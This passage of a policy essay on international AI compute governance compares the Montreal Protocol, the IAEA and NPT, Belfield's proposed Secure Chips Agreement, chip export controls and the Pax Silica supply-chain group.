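Nobody could measure the leaks from every refrigerator in the world, so the negotiators chose to count the chemicals at factories and borders:

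consumption = production + imports − exports

Each quantity is weighted by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8. Its production is (100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes. If it also imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 (potential 1.0) and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11, its consumption is 140 + 20 − 30 = 130 weighted tonnes.

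The limits are percentages of what the country consumed in 1986. If it consumed 200 weighted tonnes that year, a 25% limit allows 50, and the country must cut its consumption by 80. Production has a separate limit, which stops a country from making unlimited amounts for export. Chemicals that a factory destroys or turns entirely into other products don't count.

The Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption, production plus imports minus exports, would suit AI chips fairly well, with H100-equivalents in place of ozone-depleting potentials. If a country made 2 million H100-equivalents, imported 1 million and exported 2.5 million, its consumption would be 500,000. But chips work for years, so the treaty would also have to count those already in use. The figure could also mislead, because companies can rent chips in other countries over the internet, so a country that imports no chips might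 still train large models.

### Cuts that the parties could tighten

The original Protocol would only have halved CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. As scientific evidence showed worse damage to the ozone layer, the parties tightened the schedule. Industrial countries had to freeze consumption at the 1986 level in 1989, cut it to 25% of that level by 1994, and end it by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person got ten extra years to comply, and their final deadline was 2010.

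A procedure called adjustment made this speed possible. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties may then tighten the limits on any chemical the Protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

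Every UN member has joined the Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

Adjustment may be the most useful of these devices for AI, because limits on computing power go out of date quickly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that borrows partly from the CWC. Countries would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limits. Miotti expected these limits to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. The draft's starting cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, was already below the compute used for the largest models of 2023.

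The United States and China might not let other countries outvote them on such a limit. In practice, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a major power would react to losing a vote. That power could also leave the treaty, since any party may withdraw with a year's notice after four years under the CFC limits.

### Trade measures against countries that stay outside

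A country that refuses to join a production treaty can gain by selling what the members have stopped making. Both treaties reduce this incentive by restricting trade with non-parties. CWC members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals or, since April 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for a permitted purpose and will not be resold.

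The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties in stages. From 1990, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties. UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces the 1987 wording, which barred only developing countries from exporting CFCs to non-parties, starting in 1993. Industrial countries could still export, but they could no longer subtract those sales when calculating their consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-party reduced what they could use at home. A later amendment replaced these rules with an export ban for all parties.

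The parties also agreed to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from non-parties. They then considered products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 they decided that banning these imports was not feasible, because customs officers had no practical way to tell how a board had been cleaned.

Two provisions made these trade measures fairer and more effective. The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* exempts non-parties that can prove they follow its limits. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the limits to protect its exports. The Protocol also could not enter into force until it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, so the trade measures covered most of the market from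 the start.

Trade measures on AI chips would be powerful if the main producers all took part, because a country outside the treaty could then buy new AI chips only from China or smugglers. If the treaty could take effect only once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had joined, the United States would have a veto, since it has far more than a third.

But the circuit board problem would be worse for AI. A company in a non-member country could sell AI services to customers in member countries, and a chatbot's answer does not show which chips produced it. Members would have to restrict the services as well, or require providers to prove where they run their models. They would also have to stop their own data centres from renting chips to customers in non-member countries.

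Smuggling is the other weakness. A black market in CFCs grew during the 1990s as legal supplies became scarce. In 1997 the parties agreed that every country must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, including recycled ones. AI chips are worth far more per kilogram than refrigerants, so licences alone would probably stop less smuggling of chips than of CFCs.

### Paying poorer countries to take part

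China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and poorer ones did not want to pay for the remedy. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to buy new equipment to use a different coolant, for example, the fund can pay the additional cost. Industrial countries provide the money, and they share control of it equally with developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

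The arrangement also protects the recipients if the money doesn't arrive. A developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot comply because it has not received enough funding or technology, and they may not begin non-compliance procedures against it while they decide what to do.

A chip treaty could offer poorer countries a share of computing time or cheap access to approved models, but deciding how much they should get would be much harder than it was for ozone. The Protocol's preamble describes the sum needed for ozone protection as "predictable", and engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory. Nobody can confidently estimate what a country would lose over 20 years by having less AI.

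### Few producers, and something else to sell

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore negotiate with a few firms and check their output instead of dealing with millions of users. AI chip production is even more concentrated, so this part of the comparison holds.

The producers' interests changed when substitutes became feasible. American companies resisted controls for years, but in 1986 their lobby group accepted the idea of international limits, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell more expensive replacements, which few customers would buy while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. Electronics makers found that they didn't need a replacement, because they could wash circuit boards with water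 or skip the cleaning.

The substitutes included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. The parties added HFCs to the Protocol in 2016, and most industrial countries must cut their use to 15% of an agreed baseline by 2036. A treaty can survive an imperfect substitute if the parties can control the substitute too.

Nvidia has no comparable product to switch to. Data-centre chips bring in most of its revenue, and customers buy them for the same computing power that makes them dangerous. The closest thing to a safe substitute would be a chip with built-in limits on what it can run. Buyers would gain nothing from those limits, so they would choose such a chip only if the law required it.

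### A target that keeps moving

CFC-11 does the same damage per tonne today as it did in 1987, so the negotiators could set a schedule that ended permanently at zero. Counting AI chips in H100-equivalents would correct for rising chip speed, but not for better algorithms. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved each year, a limit meant to hold ability steady would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years and keep falling. Zero is not a realistic end point because the chips have so many harmless uses. The parties would have to negotiate new cuts indefinitely, and each cut would affect more legitimate users than the last.

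Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is also unusually easy to check from outside, because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018 scientists at atmospheric monitoring stations reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although governments had declared almost no production. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would have to find the data centre and then work out what its chips had been doing.

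## The nuclear agency as a model, and a proposed Secure Chips Agreement

People who want an international inspectorate for AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Uranium, like AI chips, has both civilian and military uses. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't using them to make bombs, and its other staff help countries use nuclear technology.

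### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 as a kind of bank for nuclear material. The nuclear powers would hand over material, and the agency would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957, but the bank never operated because the United States and then the Soviet Union supplied other countries directly. Inspections were voluntary in those years, and countries accepted them mainly to reassure their suppliers.

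The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, made inspections a legal duty for most of the world. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, which all five had tested before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, the members without nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the more advanced members promise to share it. The five nuclear powers also promise to negotiate on disarmament.

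Article III of the NPT also bars members from exporting nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards will cover the material. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), considers this exchange of inspection for assistance essential. He argues that such a bargain between rich and poor countries can decide whether a new international regime succeeds.

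### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's books, count and weigh the material, and take samples. They also leave seals and cameras behind, so that nobody can move the material unnoticed between visits. The central method, called material accountancy, works like a shop's stocktake:

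material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg. If the inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, it may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it.

The IAEA judges how much a loss matters by using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before American and Israeli attacks. If all of it was at 60%, it contained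 about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Accountancy is least accurate in plants that handle liquids and powders. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. AI chips would be easier to count because they are separate objects that can each carry a unique number.

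Inspectors also need to discover a theft before the thief can build a bomb, which the IAEA calls timely detection. The agency estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to 12 months. An older edition of the IAEA's glossary gives its usual detection goals as one month for plutonium metal, three months for plutonium in used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. A country could therefore make bomb parts from plutonium metal before inspectors were due to detect the theft.

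A chip agency could work out similar figures. Suppose it wanted to detect training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that several governments considered in 2023 and 2024. With H100 chips at 40% utilisation, such a run would take about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. Annual inspections would be far too infrequent. Like any limit on compute, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

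### Iraq, North Korea and the countries outside the treaty

Iraq was an NPT member throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers found a large secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at the same site. The earlier inspections had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete.

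The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear work, including research and equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared material.

The protocol is voluntary, and Findlay listed Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among the countries where it was not in force. According to the IAEA, 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol. The agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 countries. In another 61, it was confident only about the material they had declared.

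In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors in North Korea suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the IAEA in 1994, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice, so a country can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

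India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and materials in those countries. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed, at American urging, to sell civilian nuclear technology to India anyway. Suppliers in a chip agreement would be similarly tempted to sell to a large customer that refused to join.

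War can also stop inspections. The agency halted its work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A year later its director, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim peace deal between the United States and Iran entitled his inspectors to return. But *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported in November that Iran, citing American threats, was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, and that they could not verify its uranium stockpile.

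Despite these failures, nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, and today nine do. The NPT is part of the reason, as are American promises to defend allies and the cost of building a bomb. The inspections are also cheap. The IAEA's regular budget for all its work in 2022–23 was about $420 million, and in 2024 it carried out over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

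### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 several academics, companies and political leaders, including Guterres, suggested an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The idea returned to the news in September 2026, when AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one such appeal. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, also cited nuclear weapons as a danger that governments had managed to control. But Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that such an agency was unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

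Microsoft looked beyond the IAEA in its study, inviting experts to write about the agencies that oversee aviation and finance, the UN's climate science panel, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. The study concluded that choosing one agency to copy mattered less than deciding which jobs needed doing: watching for severe risks, setting standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to the technology. The IAEA does most of these itself, but in finance several bodies share them.

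Microsoft also proposed that a network of government AI safety institutes develop standards, that developers notify their governments about highly capable models, and that governments license the companies that rent out computing power. These companies would check their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Microsoft itself rents out computing power, so the licences would regulate its own business, but a costly licence could also keep smaller competitors out.

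Findlay drew several lessons from the IAEA's history:

- **One treaty should create both the agency and the duties it checks.** Because the IAEA is older than the NPT, countries that never joined the treaty can sit on the agency's board and judge whether others have broken it.
- **No single country should have a veto.** The IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions by simple majority. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by every country on a fixed list.
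- **Companies should take part from the start.** The IAEA kept the nuclear industry at a distance, which Findlay calls a flaw. This would do more harm in AI, where private companies lead the research.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, set out a four-part plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), complaining that the 2023 proposals lacked substance. He assumed that the most capable models would continue to need far more compute than others. If they didn't, much of the plan would lose its purpose.

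The first part is national regulation. A company planning a training run above a set amount of compute would have to tell its government, and later might also have to show that the run was acceptably safe and wait for approval. It would also have to protect its models from theft. Operators of large data centres would report how customers used their chips, and regulators could delay the release of a model that failed safety tests. The threshold is based on compute because a company knows how much a run will need before it starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterwards.

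Belfield based this part of the plan on a US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, within months of the plan's publication. The European Union's AI law has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

An International AI Agency would then harmonize the national rules. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, monitor countries' compliance, and help more countries benefit from the technology. It would begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually inspect the largest data centres, perhaps by opening randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Under a rival 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify each country's regulation and leave governments to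 inspect companies.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept all this. Its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant, much as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Each chip would have its own number in a registry, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible. Auditors would check a random sample, and later chips might confirm their own location or stop working without a renewed permit.

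The agreement is also meant to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract AI companies with lax rules as tax havens attract money. Members would refuse to sell such a country new chips until it complied. American-led export controls already work partly this way, but they have no agreed safety rules that a buyer can follow to gain access.

The last part is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly pay for a huge cluster of chips and train frontier models on it. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States leads. The partnership would start with a pilot and grow if the pilot went well. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership for a time, which would bring most of the largest training runs into one project.

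Belfield uses his own judgment to rank the partnership against a purely corporate project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. He also argues that costs will push companies towards sharing, because a leading cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. That argument weakened in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, mostly with money from private investors.

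### What each side gives and gets

| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States and other chip-producing countries | Some export sales, and access for monitors to their own data centres | Knowledge of large training runs abroad, and protection from countries with laxer rules |
| Importing countries that accept safeguards | National AI rules, chip tracking and outside monitoring | Advanced chips in large quantities, and help with skills and computing |
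| AI companies | Advance notice of large runs, safety tests and better security | Permission to build large clusters, and similar rules in each country |
| Allies in the partnership | Money, equipment and skilled staff | Access to its models, and consultation but probably no vote |
| Countries that refuse | No new duties | No large purchases of advanced chips |

The partnership could undermine the Secure Chips Agreement if it bought all the newest chips. Belfield proposes releasing chips to other users in participating countries once the partnership has moved on to the next generation. A country such as the United Arab Emirates could then accept every inspection in order to get the newest chips and still receive only older ones.

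### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Belfield likens training a frontier model to enriching uranium. Both are slow, expensive industrial processes that need rare equipment, large buildings and a lot of electricity. The chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods on the main suppliers' list has between six and 59.

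A chip agreement would have another advantage over the NPT because chips go out of date. North Korea kept its plutonium when it left the treaty, and plutonium remains usable for thousands of years. A country that left a chip agreement would also keep its chips, but within a few years they would be too slow to compete at the frontier. The threat to withhold new chips would therefore remain effective for longer than any threat available under the NPT.

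Private companies, however, buy AI chips by the million, whereas governments ran almost the whole nuclear industry in the 1950s, so a treaty among governments covered nearly everyone who mattered. Belfield replies that the agency need only watch the few companies able to do frontier training, and that advanced AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips. This is convincing for chips in known data centres, but he also thought that smuggling was fairly small. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If someone gathered those chips together, they would be enough for about 20 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A registry would have to work much better than the present controls.

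Software is also far easier to copy than plutonium. Belfield agrees that this is true of a finished model, but argues that governments should act before and during training, which still needs a vast amount of equipment. Nuclear history partly supports his argument. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to several countries, but each buyer still had to build a plant and enrich the uranium. Someone who steals an AI model, however, has the finished product. Controls on training can't recall a model that someone has stolen or that its developer has published for download.

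The nuclear bargain is also easier to offer because civilian fuel differs from bomb material. Iran's Bushehr power station runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while a modern weapon typically needs about 90%. An AI agency could not promise countries the useful technology and withhold the dangerous kind, because the same model may help a biologist find a vaccine or a weapon. Belfield suggests letting licensed companies offer access to a central model while inspectors watch for copying and dangerous modifications. This might work for a model that stays on guarded computers, but customers would depend on whoever controlled it.

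Critics also doubt that governments agree enough about the danger. The world had seen what nuclear weapons could do by 1957, but experts still dispute how dangerous future AI models will be. Belfield expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. They could show, for instance, how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. But governments can accept the same test results and still disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

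Time is a bigger problem. The IAEA did not have a standard agreement for inspecting a country's whole nuclear industry until the early 1970s, well over a decade after it opened, and the Additional Protocol came only in 1997. Belfield replies that an AI agency could also begin with modest tasks and gain powers gradually. That is probably the only way governments would accept one, but an agency that took 13 years to gain inspection powers would miss about three generations of leading chips.

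Many countries also resent the NPT's permanent division between those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and Findlay warns against repeating it for AI. Belfield accepts that his agreement could look unfair, particularly to large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia. It would be less unequal than the NPT in one way, because chip producers would also have to regulate and monitor their own AI companies. But the partnership would restore the inequality by giving the United States and its allies the strongest models.

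China's role is the hardest part of the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the NPT together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Belfield expects an AI agency to consist of American allies without China, because of the wider US-China rivalry, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of spying. He argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would still benefit China, since China could regain access to chips by accepting safeguards. But China would have to let an agency run by its rivals monitor its data centres while those rivals built a joint project to stay ahead of it.

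Belfield suggests that the partnership could reassure China by sharing its test results and perhaps allowing inspections. That would be closer to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side inspected the other, than to the NPT.

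## Export controls and the Pax Silica supply-chain group

The Secure Chips Agreement would offer chips to any country that accepted inspection. Currently, the countries that supply AI chips and the machines for making them agree among themselves on what to withhold, and the buyers have no part in the decision. Each supplier government then applies the result through its own export controls, which are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad.

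### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It operated from Paris without a treaty and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country. A 1951 law also allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that shipped banned goods.

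Companies still evaded export controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines after telling the Japanese authorities that they were simpler models. American officials believed the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became known only because an employee of a trading company reported it.

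CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Its members, together with Russia and several other former communist countries, replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they agreed on it in December 1995. Wassenaar has 42 members, including India, which joined in 2017, but not China. According to the founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state.

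Wassenaar has one control list for weapons and another for dual-use goods and technology. Entries describe products by their technical properties, such as the wavelength of light in a lithography machine, so they can also cover products that nobody sells yet. Members promise to require licences for the listed items, but they don't promise to refuse any particular sale. If one government refuses a licence for dual-use goods, it tells the others. They may still allow the same goods to be sold to the same buyer, but they are supposed to report it within 60 days. Members can't veto each other's exports as they could under CoCom, but any member can still block a new list entry because additions require consensus.

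Russia can use that veto. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have been trying to keep advanced chips out of Russian missiles, giving Russia good reason to block new entries on chips and chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. In 2023 and 2024, Britain, France, Spain, Canada and others instead added nearly identical controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States began letting companies export such items without a licence to countries with matching controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls.

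### American chip controls since 2022

The United States restricted AI chips without waiting for Wassenaar. On 7 October 2022, its Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The rule also covers many chips that factories abroad make with American software or equipment. TSMC uses both, so the United States can stop a Taiwanese factory from making an AI chip for a Chinese designer.

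The department identifies the chips by a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip scores about the same in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit because the score multiplies speed by the length of the numbers.

The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 and sold China the H800, which had the same score as the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added limits on the score per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the 2,400 at which an exporter would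 have had to notify the department about a chip of that size. A treaty that defined AI chips by a numerical threshold would have the same problem, since designers could aim just below it.

American policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have let 18 allies buy chips freely and capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with higher caps for governments that agreed to security terms. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it began considering licences case by case for the H200, whose performance score is more than six times the H20's.

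China also controls a supply-chain bottleneck, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist, and in October China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year as part of a trade truce. Governments can trade away export controls like these because they are partly bargaining tools, but a limit meant to prevent an AI disaster would lose its purpose if a country could negotiate its way out of it.

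### The Dutch and Japanese measures

American controls on chipmaking tools would have achieved little if Dutch and Japanese companies had taken over the sales. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding on further limits, but they never published the text. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced rules that do not name China. Japan's rule, which took effect that July, requires export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rule followed in September and requires them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology that can still make fairly advanced chips.

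The Dutch government added two older ASML models to its export controls in 2024. China still accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales that year, so the controls left much of the company's equipment unrestricted, and stricter Dutch rules would have been expensive for ASML. Taiwan later stopped exports to particular Chinese companies. Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Infrastructure* lists this measure alongside the Dutch and Japanese ones. The paper also reports that DeepSeek's rise made American officials worry about controlled chips reaching China through third countries.

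### Pax Silica, from seven signatories to 25

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI chips and the minerals, energy, factories and transport they depend on. Jacob Helberg, the department's under secretary for economic affairs, leads it. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, but Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) does not include either among the December signatories.

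The *Pax Silica Declaration* imposes almost no duties on its signatories, who "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". On export controls, they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", which leaves each country with its own rules. The text does not name China, but the signatories object to overcapacity and dumping, which Western governments often accuse Chinese industry of. Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that the European Commission has confirmed that the declaration isn't legally binding.

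Governments joined quickly. India had not taken part in the launch, but it signed in February 2026, on the last day of its own AI summit (Bhandari, 2026). Ten more partners joined at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June: Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement, which avoids the question of its status. The summit also produced a statement on AI opportunity, signed by 35 countries, about spreading access to AI and building the infrastructure for it.

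After June, the Pax Silica group had some connection to every tight bottleneck in the chip supply chain (Nvidia, ASML, the memory makers and, less formally, TSMC), but none of its members had promised to refuse a sale.

### Tracking cargo through Panama

Pax Silica's most concrete project is the "Silicon Highway", a planned system for checking cargo that would start with a pilot involving Panama's ports and customs service. Companies would obtain credentials and attach a digital record of origin to each shipment of chips, AI equipment or critical minerals. The system would compare these records with cargo manifests and customs declarations, use AI to estimate which shipments were risky, and speed approved shipments through customs. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law. If the pilot worked, other Pax Silica countries could adopt the system.

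The funding is uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Wyckoff reports that the money for the cargo system originally came from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises chipmaking, and that the department expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million. Applications closed on 20 August, but the public listing showed total funding of $0, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not confirm by 17 November that anyone had received an award or started work.

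Even with funding, the pilot would probably do little against chip smuggling. A fast lane gives honest companies a reason to document their cargo, but smugglers can avoid it. AI chips are also light and valuable enough to ship by air, and many known smuggling cases have involved Southeast Asia, not Panama. The pilot could still show whether customs services and shippers would share the records that a chip registry would need.

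### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed a further text at a Pax Silica retreat, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the two kinds of asset that the signers want to protect:

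- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities. They count as sensitive if, for example, a hostile buyer or thief could gain a major military advantage or undue economic leverage from them.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The declaration also proposes five working groups on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains, and the security and resilience of the technology itself.

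Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not oblige a country to refuse, license or report chip sales. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the signers have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system for limiting exports to China. Wassenaar members at least share a list. The Pax Silica working groups could draft one, but each government would have to put it into national law.

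The ten signers did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose governments have authority over ASML and TSMC respectively. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. But Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries disliked the vague definitions and the references to superintelligence, and feared losing some freedom to regulate. *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica* (Freitas de Sousa, 2026) names the French and Dutch governments among the critics. The Dutch doubts matter more for chips, because no other country has a company that could replace ASML.

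### The case for a suppliers' group

Supporters can argue that such groups act quickly. Japan and the Netherlands had new controls in force within a year of the American rule of October 2022, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took two decades to negotiate. Pax Silica's growth is weaker evidence, since governments will quickly sign a text that requires nothing of them.

Allies also find it easier to trust one another with secrets. To stop a front company from buying chips, governments may have to share intelligence about who owns it, and manufacturers may have to reveal their customers. Few would do this in a body that included Russia and China. A small group also needs fewer agreements. Helberg told the Financial Times that a chip's designers, the equipment used to make it and the port of export may each be in a different country. Only the few governments that control the steps hardest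 to replace have to cooperate, though the controls may fail if one of them doesn't.

### Objections, and China's response

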